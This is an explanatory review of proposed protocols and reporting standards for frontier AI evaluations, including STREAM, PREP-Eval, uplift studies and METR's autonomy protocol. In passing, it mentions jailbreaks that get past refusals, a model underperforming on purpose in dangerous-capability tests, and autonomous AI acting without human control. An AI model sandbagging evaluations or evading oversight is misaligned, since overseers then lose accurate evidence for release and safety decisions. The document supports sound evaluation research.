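# Protocol and Reporting Standards for Frontier AI Evaluations

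## What is a frontier model evaluation, and what would a protocol and a reporting standard add?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, such as the newest versions of OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. A frontier model evaluation is a structured test of what such a model can do or how it behaves. Developers, independent testers and governments run these tests before and after release, and use the results to decide whether to release the model, what safeguards to add and whether to test further. Much of the testing focuses on a few risks of large-scale harm, chiefly help with chemical and biological weapons, attacks on computer systems, and AI that acts for long stretches without human control.

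Some researchers and public bodies want these tests to work more like clinical trials, and are asking for evaluation protocols and a reporting standard. An evaluation protocol is a plan, written before testing, for what evaluators will measure, how they will measure it, and how they will analyse and interpret the results. A reporting standard lists what a published account of an evaluation must disclose. Either can exist without the other, since a developer could follow a careful plan but publish little about it, or improvise a test and publish every detail.

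### One evaluation from start to finish

Real reports often leave out steps, so an invented evaluation is easier to follow. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological ("ChemBio") capabilities and includes sample passages, several of them about a fictional model called Apex 2.7. The passages are not perfectly consistent (one mentions multiple-choice questions, another written laboratory protocols), but together they cover a test from start to finish.

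The evaluation starts with a threat model, a description of who might cause harm, how, and which of the AI's abilities would help them. Here the worry is a small group with no more training than a science undergraduate and about $15,000 to spend, trying to make one of the pathogens that the US government controls most tightly. The fictional developer assumes that specialised laboratory technique is a major barrier for many such groups, so the evaluation tests whether Apex 2.7 can give PhD-level advice when an experiment goes wrong.

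The test has 48 questions, with an average of six laboratory steps each. The model writes out a procedure and earns one point for each wholly correct step, with no partial credit. The final score is in effect the share of steps the model got right.

Next the developer has to choose which version of Apex 2.7 to test, because a model goes through many versions before release. It tests a near-final version without safeguards and the final version with them. Safeguards, also called mitigations, are measures against harmful use, such as training the model to refuse, filtering its outputs, or removing dangerous knowledge. A low score from the version with safeguards could mean that the model lacks the knowledge or only that it refused to answer, and users do find ways around refusals (jailbreaks).

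Elicitation is evaluators' effort to bring out a model's best performance. In the example, staff instruct the model to answer as a senior scientist and reason step by step, and they connect it to scientific databases and calculators. A separate team spends 240 person-hours trying to get past the safeguards.

Five experts with doctorates in microbiology grade the answers. Three of them mark each one without knowing whether a person or a model wrote it. They disagree on 23% of the questions, discuss those, and drop 7% of the responses because they cannot agree on a mark. Many real tests use a second AI model as the grader instead, which is cheaper but leaves open how well its marks match those of experts.

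Apex 2.7 averages 47.3% over ten full runs. The 95% confidence interval, a range that shows how far chance could have moved the average, is 42.1% to 52.5%. The best single run scores 68.8%.

A score like this means little without a comparison. The fictional developer had said in advance that a score below 60%, the level that science undergraduates reach, would be strong evidence that the model lacks the capability of concern. The 60% mark is a rule-out threshold, a score below which evaluators will conclude that a capability is absent. A score of 60% or more would be only minor evidence that the model has the capability, and would call for further tests.

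Since 47.3% and the top of its interval are both below the line, the developer could conclude that this danger is absent and move towards release. But McCaslin and colleagues' example includes a second result. With better scaffolding (software around the model that supplies tools and manages its steps), a larger computing allowance and the best of five attempts, the same final model averages 63.7%, and the test no longer rules out the danger. Which figure is fairer is debatable, since a novice may not be able to tell which of five answers is best. A protocol would require the developer to settle that question before seeing either figure, and a reporting standard of the kind McCaslin and colleagues propose would require it to publish both.

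### Kinds of evaluation

The Apex 2.7 test is a capability evaluation, which measures what a model can do when evaluators try hard to draw out its abilities. A safety evaluation, as the term is used here, measures whether the model and the product around it behave acceptably, for instance whether the safeguards withstand a determined attack. People often use "safety evaluation" loosely for both. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of frontier model developers, covers capabilities but not tests of safeguards or alignment (whether a model pursues what its developers intend). A release decision usually needs both kinds of evaluation. A dangerous capability may be tolerable behind strong safeguards, but a developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot easily withdraw the model if its safeguards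 fail.

Several developers have published frontier AI safety frameworks, which name in advance the capabilities that would pose intolerable risk without safeguards. The Forum describes three common ways of checking whether a model has one of these capabilities. In a relative capability assessment, the developer compares a new model with an older one that it has already judged safe enough. If the new model scores consistently lower on the relevant tests, the developer may stop there. In a bottleneck assessment, the developer tests for a skill that experts think stands between an attacker and serious harm, as in the Apex 2.7 example. In a threat simulation, the developer has people or systems work through a large part of the dangerous task, in a harmless form, with and without the model.

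The methods behind these assessments vary widely in the time and effort they take. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a set scoring method, and evaluators can run one quickly on many models. Some benchmarks test agents, which are models that act through software tools over many steps. One common format scores the model on whether it finds a string of text hidden in a computer system. In red-teaming, experts spend time freely probing the model for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards. This is deeper but narrower than a benchmark, and according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, testers there usually try each scenario only once. The Institute warns against making strong claims from automated tests alone. In what it calls a pilot approach, it starts with automated tests that take a few days, then moves to expert red-teaming,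 and sometimes to studies with human participants, when the early results are surprising or worrying.

Those studies, known as human uplift studies, measure whether people do a task better with the AI than with existing tools such as internet search. Many are randomised controlled trials, in which chance decides who gets the AI. Their results can differ greatly from what benchmark scores suggest. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the largest public uplift study on laboratory biology, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a real laboratory. Their tasks modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, with non-pathogenic materials. About half had only the internet, and the rest also had the leading models of summer 2025, which had outscored experts on some biology benchmarks. Four of the 77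 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

This is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. The team had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but there were only nine successes in total, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues also caution against treating the result as a worst case, because models improve and more practised users might get more help from them.

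### Who runs evaluations and where the results appear

Developers run most of the tests that decide a release, since they have the model first and can test it during training. They also have a commercial interest in the outcome. Third-party evaluators are organisations other than the developer that test the model, including private groups, non-profits and government institutes. The UK institute, which has been building its team since November 2023, tests some models before release under arrangements with their developers. As a state body, it can draw on national security information that companies lack. Other governments have similar bodies. The EU AI Office's safety unit, France's INESIA and Singapore's AI Safety Institute all contribute to the series that includes the AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on a Canadian government website.

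Outside testers depend on the developer for access. The UK institute asks for a version of the model without refusal training, the ability to turn off safeguards, and enough time to finish testing before release. Even with these, it considers the science too immature for an independent evaluation to certify a system as safe.

Results mostly appear in a model report, also called a system card or model card, which the developer publishes with the model. It often looks like a scientific paper, though it usually has to be ready on a commercial schedule. Government institutes also publish some findings. Some details should not be published, since a full account of a biological weapons test could help someone build such a weapon. In such cases, McCaslin and colleagues suggest an attestation, a statement by an independent party that it has seen the withheld details.

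### What medicine does, and the terms it supplies

Clinical researchers have one checklist, SPIRIT, for a trial's protocol and another, CONSORT, for the report of the finished trial. The protocol sets out the trial's rationale, aim, methods and organisation. *SPIRIT 2025 statement* (Chan, Boutron and colleagues, 2025) lists 34 items, including the primary outcome, the reasoning behind the sample size, who will be blind to the treatment, and how analysts will deal with missing data. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists 30 items, worded to match SPIRIT's where possible. One item links the report to the protocol by asking for important changes made after the trial began, including any outcome or analysis not specified beforehand, with the reason. CONSORT first appeared in 1996, 17 years before SPIRIT. The evidence that CONSORT helped is encouraging but limited.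 Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials, in which journals that endorsed CONSORT published fuller reports on 25 of 27 items. They add that this cannot prove cause, and better journals may attract better reports. The review also measured how complete the reports were, not how sound the trials were.

STREAM is a counterpart to CONSORT. The closest counterpart to SPIRIT is *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, which sets out a step-by-step protocol for AI evaluations. Both proposals rely on a few terms from trial practice.

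- Pre-registration means depositing a time-stamped protocol before the results are known, so that later changes can be seen. As Carro and colleagues point out, it leaves researchers free to depart from the plan; it makes the departures visible.
- A statistical analysis plan is the part of a protocol that fixes the metrics, the estimates, the measures of uncertainty and the decision rules.
- A confirmatory analysis is one that researchers fixed in advance to answer a stated question.
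- An exploratory analysis is one that they chose or changed after seeing data. It is useful for finding problems and weaker as proof.

The laboratory trial illustrates all four. Hong and colleagues pre-registered it before the participants started. They registered the statistical analysis plan separately, after the study had begun but before unblinding, the point at which analysts learn who was in which group. By then they had replaced one statistical test because successes were too rare for it to be reliable, and their paper reports the change and the reason. They also lowered the threshold for success on the virus production task after the study had ended, again before unblinding, to a level that staff could reach with the small volumes of material provided. The comparison of 5.2% with 6.6% is the confirmatory analysis. In an exploratory analysis, they pooled all five tasks in a model built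 afterwards and estimated that success on a typical task was about 1.4 times as likely with AI, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

Among participants who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of those with AI succeeded at growing cells, against 62.5% of those without, a statistically significant difference. A writer could have alarmed readers by leading with that result, or reassured them by leading with the core tasks and not mentioning how few successes there were. Because the team put its main outcome in a public registry before the first session, readers can tell which comparison it had set out to make. Registration could not make that comparison more precise, and the core-task data were consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate to a quarter of what it was without AI to AI raising it more than two and a half times.

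## Why do researchers say that current evaluation reports are not enough?

Unlike Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, a typical model report has no pre-registered plan for readers to check it against. Researchers who want this to change complain that evaluators do not know well enough what their tests measure, and that their reports leave out information an outsider would need to judge the results. The calls for an "evaluation science" focus on the tests and argue mostly from principle and from the history of other fields. Evidence about the reports came later, and it is much stronger for some of the alleged faults than for others.

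### A science of evals

*We Need A 'Science of Evals'* (2024), an early call for more rigorous testing from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation that tests models itself, argued that developers already tie release decisions to evaluations and that laws may come to do the same. Holding a model back can cost its developer a great deal, and the developer may contest the decision in court. Evaluations therefore have to withstand hostile scrutiny, and Apollo Research thought that in early 2024 they could not.

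The main evidence was that scores depend heavily on how prompts are worded and formatted. In a 2023 study that the post cites, subtle changes to prompt formatting moved the accuracy of open-source models by up to 76 percentage points. Anthropic had found that relabelling the answer options from (A) to (1), or adding a space before an answer, could shift a score by about five points. These models were far weaker than today's, and newer ones may be less sensitive to such changes. But the problem is greater for dangerous capabilities, because evaluators want to know the best performance that anyone could get out of a model. A low score may mean that the model cannot do the task, or only that nobody has found the right prompt yet.

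Apollo Research compares AI evaluation to aviation. Pioneers in the early twentieth century worked mainly on getting aircraft to fly reliably, manufacturers and governments agreed on basic norms between about 1920 and 1950, and regulators enforced detailed standards backed by statistics only after about 1960. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities were still near the start of a similar process. In a mature field, evaluators could say exactly what a test measures, how much of the range of possible inputs it covers, whether a rerun gives the same result, and how well results on today's models predict the behaviour of later ones. They could also offer statistical guarantees, such as that a bad outcome is less likely than 1 in 10,000 under normal use.

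The post asks public funders and the large AI companies to pay for research on these questions, and asks researchers to talk to lawmakers early. It contains no protocol or checklist. The newsletter *2024 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2024) supported the message but commented on "reinventing the wheel", a fair concern because other disciplines have spent decades on measurement. In early 2025, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy wrote in a call for proposals that capability evaluations were "not on track" for the role that governments and companies expected them to play. It offered grants that it expected to range from $0.2 million to $5 million.

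### What drugs and cars suggest

Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), a group that includes researchers at Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Anthropic and universities, draw on those other disciplines in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*. They describe a science as having theories that lead to testable hypotheses, instruments whose readings are consistent and hold outside the laboratory, and a practice of refining all of these over time. AI researchers instead build benchmarks quickly and expect them to be nearly useless within months.

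One of three lessons that Weidinger and colleagues draw from the history of product safety is that tests improved safety when they tracked real-world outcomes, which meant monitoring products after release as well as before. For example, a US database of reported side effects helped reveal heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, which led to a warning and an adjusted dosage for the most affected group, males aged 12 to 17. By contrast, according to a count they cite, fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations up to December 2023 considered how people interact with the system.

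Good measures also change as people learn. Early road safety campaigns blamed drivers. Regulators later made the car's own "crashworthiness" a target, and in Europe they widened it to cover pedestrians and cyclists. Similarly, if monitoring shows that a model's code runs but users misread and misapply it, the developer could add a test of how legible the code is.

The final lesson is that lasting institutions need funding, such as those the US funded for drugs and cars. In 2022, running HELM, Stanford's broad suite of benchmarks, once on 30 models took $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and 20,000 hours of computing on specialised chips for the open ones.

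Weidinger and colleagues want investment, shared tools, and tests designed for particular uses, perhaps starting with the riskiest, such as medicine and law. The tools would include reporting templates. They say that the model card template, which asks developers to break results down by demographic group, made that practice more common because developers have to run the test before they can fill in the form. This is a useful argument for reporting standards because it suggests they can change what people do before writing a report, but the paper gives no figures for the increase.

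They acknowledge that the comparison with medicine has a limit. A drug trial tests a treatment for a stated condition, but developers design generative AI for open-ended use, so it is hard to say what a test should measure. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, take this as a reason to learn from the social sciences, where researchers routinely have to measure disputed concepts, and to let people with different kinds of expertise help debate what those concepts mean.

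### Declare and Justify

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, makes the most demanding proposal and the most specific about what a developer should write down. It examines the step from a test result to a claim of safety. Evaluators cannot ask a model to carry out a real attack, so they design safer stand-ins called proxy tasks. If the model fails these tasks, the developer concludes that it lacks the dangerous capability. That conclusion holds only if three assumptions are true.

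- The evaluators have thought of every relevant way in which the model could cause harm. For misuse by people this may be defensible, if the evaluators know as much as the attackers do, though that is hard against a well-resourced state. An AI acting on its own may notice routes that no human thought of.
- Success at the proxy is necessary for success at the real task. If there is another route to the harm, a model can fail the proxy and still be dangerous.
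- The evaluators drew out the model's full ability. For misuse, they can get some assurance by working with a version that has no safety training and by fine-tuning it, while the public gets only monitored access. For autonomous AI, Barnett and Thiergart see no clear way to justify the assumption, partly because a model might underperform on purpose.

Elicitation decided the invented Apex 2.7 test, which stopped ruling out the danger once staff made a stronger attempt.

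Developers also use tests on current models to predict whether the next one will be dangerous. They look for precursors, lesser abilities they expect to appear first. This adds seven assumptions. Three are the ones above, applied to future threats and to precursors. The others are that the precursors must come first, that getting from them to the dangerous ability takes enough extra computing for evaluators to notice in time, that evaluators are tracking everything that improves models, and that their forecasts are accurate. Barnett and Thiergart think the tracking may be feasible if developers report honestly, but that nobody can currently give a rigorous justification for the assumptions about order and extra computing.

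These researchers want regulators to require developers to publish a list of their assumptions and justify each one, except where publication would help an attacker, and to have outside experts review the list. They say development should stop if the tests show unacceptable danger, if the list is missing, or if the justifications are inadequate. For high-risk systems, they say the assumptions should hold with very high probability.

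Some of these demands are much harder to meet than others. An expert needs only hours or days to write down why a proxy task is necessary for the real one, and this gives reviewers a specific claim to challenge. But Barnett and Thiergart say that several of the assumptions cannot currently be justified, so a regulator who applied the halt rule as written to a high-risk system that relied on them would have to stop its development now. Someone who rejects that conclusion can still accept the duty to declare the assumptions. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluations are worth running even when the assumptions fail, as long as nobody uses the results to argue that a system is safe.

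### Missing methods: the Frontier Lag audit

None of these texts measures how often reports leave things out. The largest count of omissions comes from *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, May 2026, revised September 2026), which audits academic papers that test language models on applied tasks. It does not cover developers' own model reports. The evidence on those comes mainly from a comparison of 2025 reports with the STREAM standard.

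Gringras and Salahshoor registered a protocol and searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, for papers dated from January 2022 to April 2026. The search returned 112,303 records, of which 18,574 met their criteria. They used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to read every title and abstract, and the full text of the 4,766 papers they could get in a readable format. Two people separately coded a sample as a check.

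For each paper, the researchers compared the strongest model tested with the strongest model available on the date of the test. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale and sets GPT-5 at 150. The median gap was 10.45 points, roughly 30% more than separates Claude Opus 4.5 from the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and it grew by 4.07 points a year (95% confidence interval 3.75 to 4.45). These figures are from the paper's results section. Its abstract gives higher ones, 10.85 and 5.53.

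The size of the gap is uncertain because most papers omit the date of the evaluation, which is itself a finding. Only 877 of 4,757 full texts (18.4%) gave it. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that the evaluation took place 180 days before publication. The median gap is 14.84 points if they assume no delay and 3.83 if they assume a year. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and had a model on the scale, it was 3.52. The gap has the same direction in every case, but 10.45 is not a reliable estimate of its size.

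Many papers omit the settings used to test a model. For example, many recent models have a reasoning mode, in which they work through a problem at length before answering, and this can change results a great deal. Of 524 full texts that tested a model with this feature, 111 (21.2%) reported whether it was on. Among papers on models able to use tools, 5.6% reported whether the model had any. Prompting strategy was reported more often, at 71.9%. Only 36 of 3,052 papers (about 1.2%) disclosed every setting that applied, although the share rose from 0.6% in 2023 to 3% in the partial year 2026. An earlier audit, cited by Gringras and Salahshoor, covered 159 medical papers in leading journals. Of these, 96.9% gave the model version, 49.1% gave the exact prompt, and 15.1% addressed the randomness of the model's answers.

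An estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" or language models in general that the tests could not support, because the papers had tested only particular models. The odds of this rose by about 23% with each later year of publication.

The audit has weaknesses, some of which are visible because its protocol was registered. Gringras and Salahshoor added the full-text counts after registration. Their registered measure used only abstracts, 2.2% of which mentioned reasoning mode, though few authors would put such a setting in an abstract. They also replaced the language model they had planned to use with a cheaper one. The protocol required them to stop if agreement between models on which system a paper had mainly tested fell below 0.80, but they continued when it was 0.792. Contrary to one of their predictions, papers with negative conclusions about AI did not use models further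 behind the frontier than papers with positive ones.

It is well documented that academic papers leave out methods. Gringras and Salahshoor suggest that the cost of access, slow publication and old reporting habits explain the pattern, but they did not test these causes. They also did not rerun any of the papers' evaluations, so they cannot say whether a newer model or fuller settings would have changed a conclusion.

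### Other alleged faults

Critics also say that developers change the conditions of a benchmark and then compare the new scores with those from the old conditions. In 2023, for example, Google reported a record for its Gemini Ultra model on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, with a new prompting method. According to Apollo Research, GPT-4 still scored higher when evaluators sampled 32 answers and took the majority vote. Days later, Microsoft claimed the record with another prompting method.

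In a later case, OpenAI's o3 scored 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which earlier models had scored below 2%. Open Philanthropy noted that o3 had used far more computing per answer, and that OpenAI had run the test itself and had access to the benchmark. These facts do not make the score wrong, but comparing the scores without them would mislead. Neither case shows a developer hiding the change. A benchmark's questions can also be flawed, which is a separate problem.

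Comparisons with people can be just as hard to interpret. The same o3 scored 87.7% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, while OpenAI had found that experts with doctorates scored 69.7%. Readers can conclude little from the human score without knowing how many experts there were, whether the questions fell in their own fields, and how much time and pay they had. A model that beats unprepared experts may still do worse than prepared ones. Open Philanthropy asks for human baselines that suit the threat, often including both professionals and novices, with adequate tools, time, training and incentives.

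Researchers offer less evidence for the charge that developers test only the safeguarded model. Such testing can mislead, because a model's refusal can be mistaken for ignorance, and Barnett and Thiergart base their condition for misuse tests on this reasoning. But neither they nor Apollo Research nor Weidinger and colleagues name a developer that cleared a model on such tests alone.

A clear example of selective publication comes from a leaderboard, not a test for danger. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers, and found that a few companies could test many variants privately and publish only the score they liked. Meta had tested 27 before it released Llama 4. Choosing the highest score tends to overstate a model's ability through chance alone. If ten equally good variants each get a score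 with some random error, the highest score will on average be about one and a half standard errors above their true level.

Any claim that developers do something similar with tests for dangerous capabilities is an inference from incentives. A low score is convenient in these tests, so a developer tempted to select results would report its weakest attempt at elicitation and leave out the stronger ones. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely shows the precise conditions of a test, or whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. They distrust companies that check their own work, citing the record of other industries. They want independent auditors to see non-public information because an outsider could not detect this kind of selection in a published report.

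## What would a protocol written before testing contain?

Outsiders can spot selective reporting more easily when they can compare a report with a dated plan. The most detailed template for such a plan is PREP-Eval ("Pre-registration and REporting Protocol for AI Evaluations"). Carro and colleagues, who include university researchers and, in a personal capacity, staff of the European Commission's AI Office, call it the first comprehensive step-by-step protocol for AI evaluation. They wrote it partly in response to recent model reports from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They argue that these reports give little reason for the choice of benchmarks beyond popularity, and that readers can't tell whether the developer ran other benchmarks and omitted them.

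PREP-Eval is still a proposal. Carro, Burnell and colleagues list the paper as a manuscript under review on the project's web page, *PREP-Eval v1.0*. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a later proposal for reporting evaluations, also cites it as under review.

### A template from data mining

Carro and colleagues modelled PREP-Eval on CRISP-DM, the Cross-Industry Standard Process for Data Mining, which a large consortium created in the late 1990s. Data miners look for patterns in data that an organisation already holds, such as sales records. CRISP-DM divides their work into phases and the phases into tasks, and each task ends in a written output. Carro and colleagues say it is still the standard way to plan such projects because it is simple and practical. PREP-Eval keeps CRISP-DM's structure, its checklists, and its advice to go back a step when later work shows that an earlier choice was wrong.

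PREP-Eval makes two main changes. It adds a phase for designing experiments, because AI evaluators usually have to create their data by running experiments on a system. It also adds registration, which comes from medicine, psychology and other sciences. The paper considers software testing too, but finds it a weaker match. Software usually has a specification, so a tester can mark each result as a pass or a fail, whereas many tasks people give to AI systems have no single right answer.

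The protocol has six phases.

1. **Goals and objectives.** Evaluators state why they are running the evaluation, who will use the result and where people will use the system. They identify the exact system and version, define success, and list their resources, constraints, assumptions and risks, with a fallback for each risk.
2. **Evaluation design.** They survey the existing methods, then choose one and justify the choice, or design a new one. They also specify the analysis, including how they will measure uncertainty.
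3. **Project plan.** They write a plan with a timetable and expected outputs, circulate it for comment, and register it (step 3.2).
4. **Data collection.** They prepare the questions and the graders, run a pilot if they need one, and test the system, recording its version, its settings and any errors.
5. **Data analysis.** They look over the data, carry out the planned analyses, and check that the assumptions behind their statistics hold.
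6. **Conclusions and review.** They state which conclusions the data support, what went wrong in the process and what should happen next. They complete the registration with a final report that explains every departure from the plan (step 6.4).

An appendix breaks these phases into 38 checklists, 24 of which come before any testing. Phase 1 has 18, many about practical matters such as licences, staff and budget. The analysis plan has one, with four tasks: choose the estimators and metrics, choose the types of analysis, justify the approach, and decide how to handle uncertainty. Evaluators must check that their dataset is large enough, but no checklist requires them to show the calculation or set a rule for missing answers. PREP-Eval therefore helps more with organising a project than with working out its statistics. That suits its main intended users, small and medium-sized teams without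 an established way of running evaluations.

### Goals, objectives and estimators

Many evaluators begin with what to measure and never say why. Carro and colleagues think this can bias everything that follows, so Phase 1 separates the project goal (a question that somebody needs answered) from the technical objectives (the measurements that would answer it).

In their clearest example, which is hypothetical, police use a face recognition system, A, to search recordings from airports and railway stations, and the authorities are thinking of replacing it with a newer system, B. The project goal is to find out whether B is better than A for this job. The technical objectives are five measures of accuracy, broken down by race, gender and age and by conditions such as lighting, with an error of less than 1%. The project succeeds if the evaluators can say, for each measure, whether B is better,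 worse or not significantly different. The evaluators do not decide whether to buy B.

Success defined this way does not depend on which system wins. Another of their examples, which lacks this property, reconstructs work by Casper and colleagues (2023), who searched for prompts that would make GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, produce false statements. The reconstructed plan defines success as finding prompts that do so more than 70% of the time. A team with that target would fail if the model proved robust, so it would have a reason to keep searching until it found such prompts.

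The plan must also name an estimator. In statistics, this is a rule for turning data into an estimate of something unknown, as when a pollster uses a sample's average to estimate the population's. Carro and colleagues use the word more broadly for the main result of any evaluation, which can be a benchmark score, a statistical model that predicts how the system will do on new tasks, or an estimate of risk. Naming an estimator changes red-teaming the most. Testers who set out to find as many faults as possible end up with a list, which may be long because the model is dangerous or because the testers were thorough. Under PREP-Eval, they would instead estimate the risk from how likely each fault is and how much harm it could do.

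For the fictional Apex 2.7, the estimator is the average share of laboratory steps that the model gets right, but the developer wants to know whether the model could rescue a novice's failing experiment. If the protocol states both, a reviewer can ask how well the estimator answers the developer's question. Barnett and Thiergart want developers to declare the kind of assumption that links the two.

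### Two registrations and a rule for deviations

At step 3.2, the team deposits everything from the first three phases in a time-stamped store. The deposit can be public, or open only to a review board or a trusted third party if the contents are sensitive. At step 6.4, the team adds the final report so that readers can compare it with the earlier deposit. Carro and colleagues consider these two registrations a minimum. A team can also keep every version of its documents in a system such as GitHub. Another option is to go through phases 1 to 3 quickly, register the results and collect comments before going through all six phases properly.

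A time stamp alone does not prevent cheating, because an evaluator could run the test in secret and then register a plan that fits the results. Carro and colleagues propose having other people comment on the plan. If an oversight body or auditor requires even minor changes, a test that was already run in secret will no longer match the plan. This works only if somebody with the power to require changes reads the plan before testing starts. Carro and colleagues leave open who would receive and manage the registrations.

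PREP-Eval allows any deviation from the protocol that the evaluators can explain clearly. It marks the points where changes are most likely: after a pilot, after a first look at the data, and during the checks on the statistics. Evaluators record each change and their reason for it, then explain the changes in the final report.

Changes made after the first look at the data are the most worrying. PREP-Eval lets evaluators revise the analysis plan and decide which data to exclude at that point, when they can already see which choices would raise or lower the score. Hong and colleagues changed a statistical test before unblinding, so they could not have picked the one that favoured a group. An evaluation of a single model usually has no blinded stage, because anyone who sees the marks sees the result. Publishing the original analysis next to the revised one would be a simple safeguard, but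 the checklists do not include it.

### What the six worked cases show

Carro and colleagues filled in the protocol for five existing studies and the hypothetical face recognition case. They worked through all six phases for three of the studies, and stopped at registration for the other two and the hypothetical case.

None of the five research teams had publicly registered a plan, so Carro and colleagues reconstructed the plans from the finished papers and had to guess at details such as the timetable. The cases can therefore show what information a published paper lacks, but not what a team intended, whether PREP-Eval would have led to a better evaluation, or how much extra work it would have taken. For example, the reconstructed plan for the GPT-3 study has a target of 70%, and the study's result was 74%, but readers cannot tell whether the team had the target before it had the result.

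Casper and colleagues reported that false completions rose from 30% with ordinary prompts to 74% with prompts designed to mislead the model. They tested 100 prompts of each kind and gave no confidence interval. A rough calculation puts the 95% interval around 74% at 65% to 83%, so the rise from 30% is far too large to be chance, but the true rate may not have been above 70%. The misleading prompts were mostly about American politics and Russia, and nobody checked whether the method worked as well on other subjects.

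Didolkar and colleagues (2024) tested whether models solve mathematics problems better when their prompts include examples that need the same skill. On one benchmark, GPT-4 scored 94.3% with this method and 93.0% with a standard one. The paper gave no measure of uncertainty, so readers cannot judge whether the 1.3-point lead is meaningful. It also set the randomness of the model's answers differently in the main experiments than in others, without saying why. Shi and colleagues (2024), who built a customer service agent, did not report checking whether the models had seen the test data in training. A team working through PREP-Eval would have been prompted to consider uncertainty and data contamination before it began testing.

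Only the face recognition case has a plan written before testing, and that plan has mistakes. The evaluators would take one snapshot per second from 1,000 hours of video, which Carro and colleagues count as 360,000 snapshots instead of 3.6 million. The evaluators would also use ten faces for each of 150 combinations of race, gender and age, while aiming for an error below 1% in each breakdown. If a system correctly finds 90% of people, a sample of ten people gives a standard error of about 9.5 percentage points. Taking many snapshots of the same ten people would not solve this, because the system may keep failing on the same face. A reviewer could have caught both problems before anyone collected data, which is a good reason to circulate the plan. The mistakes also show that a team can fill in every heading and still write a plan that cannot meet its own goals.

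No case involves a test for dangerous capabilities in a frontier model, and it is unclear how well PREP-Eval would suit one. Carro and colleagues doubt that it covers everything a large developer has to do. They say it may be counterproductive when time is very short, when the work is purely exploratory, or when the team is repeating a routine test with settled methods. Much testing before a release fits one of those descriptions. They consider PREP-Eval most valuable when people will use the results as evidence, in audits and high-stakes decisions. A developer could therefore reserve it for the few tests on which its claim of safety depends.

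### What RAND and METR add

PREP-Eval does not cover human uplift studies or release decisions, both of which matter for frontier models. Carro and colleagues designed it for evaluations of an AI system itself, and say that uplift studies may need a different protocol. They do not explain how to get from a result to a release decision because that depends on how the system will be used. An error rate of 1% may be fine for software that sorts photographs but catastrophic for a self-driving car.

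*Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025), from RAND, a research organisation that advises governments, fills part of the first gap. It offers suggestions for uplift studies, for benchmarks, and for any type of evaluation of general-purpose AI (GPAI), arranged by design, implementation, execution and documentation stages. The suggestions draw on established practice in fields such as statistics, economics and biology. They aim at internal validity (the result reflects what the evaluators meant to test and not a flaw in the set-up), external validity (the result holds outside the test) and reproducibility (other people can get the same result). According to Carro and colleagues, RAND recommends pre-registration as a "gold standard" but gives few details on how to do it. Patricia Paskov, the first author of the RAND document, later co-wrote PREP-Eval, which supplies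 many of those details.

In March 2024, METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, published an example protocol that addresses how to get from a result to a decision. It covers one danger, an AI system that can complete large harmful tasks without people holding it back, including on the orders of someone who has stolen it. METR wanted a small team to be able to run the evaluation in about a month for a few million dollars.

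The team first improves the model's performance on a set of practice tasks, using fine-tuning, prompts and software tools. Then it runs the model on separate test tasks, with a computing budget worth at least twice what a person would cost for the same work. The team judges its elicitation by asking whether another team could quickly and predictably get a better result. Staff read the records of failed attempts to check that the model caused the failure, rather than the task or the software around it. If the developer needs to be 95% confident that the model is below a threshold, and the confidence interval includes the threshold, the team either reruns every task, with a correction for repeated looks at the data, or treats the model as above the threshold.

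METR also fixed the scoring in advance. It sorted tasks into seven levels by how long they take a person, from 1 to 4 minutes at level 0 to between 64 and 256 hours at level 6. Each level covers tasks four times as long as the one before. Evaluators work out the average success rate at each level and add the seven averages to get a total, L. They then convert it into a "horizon" in hours:

H = 4^L / 60

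One model might succeed on every task at level 0, on 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of tasks at the next four levels, and on none at the top two. Its total is 3.34, which gives a horizon of about 1.7 hours. A more erratic model might succeed on every task at level 0, on 70% at level 1, and on ten percentage points fewer at each later level, down to 20% at level 6. Its horizon is 2.8 hours, although it fails 30% of tasks that a person could finish in about 15 minutes. The formula lets occasional success on very long tasks make up for unreliability on short ones. That may be right for an attacker who can make many attempts, but misleading for one who has a single chance.

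Under the decision rule, if the horizon was below one hour, METR thought it unlikely that keeping, using or releasing the model, or building another with four times the effective computing, would carry more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. A model that crossed a threshold would not necessarily be dangerous, but METR advised pausing to design better tests. It warned that a developer under pressure might design those tests to get the result it wanted, and called for independent experts to examine them.

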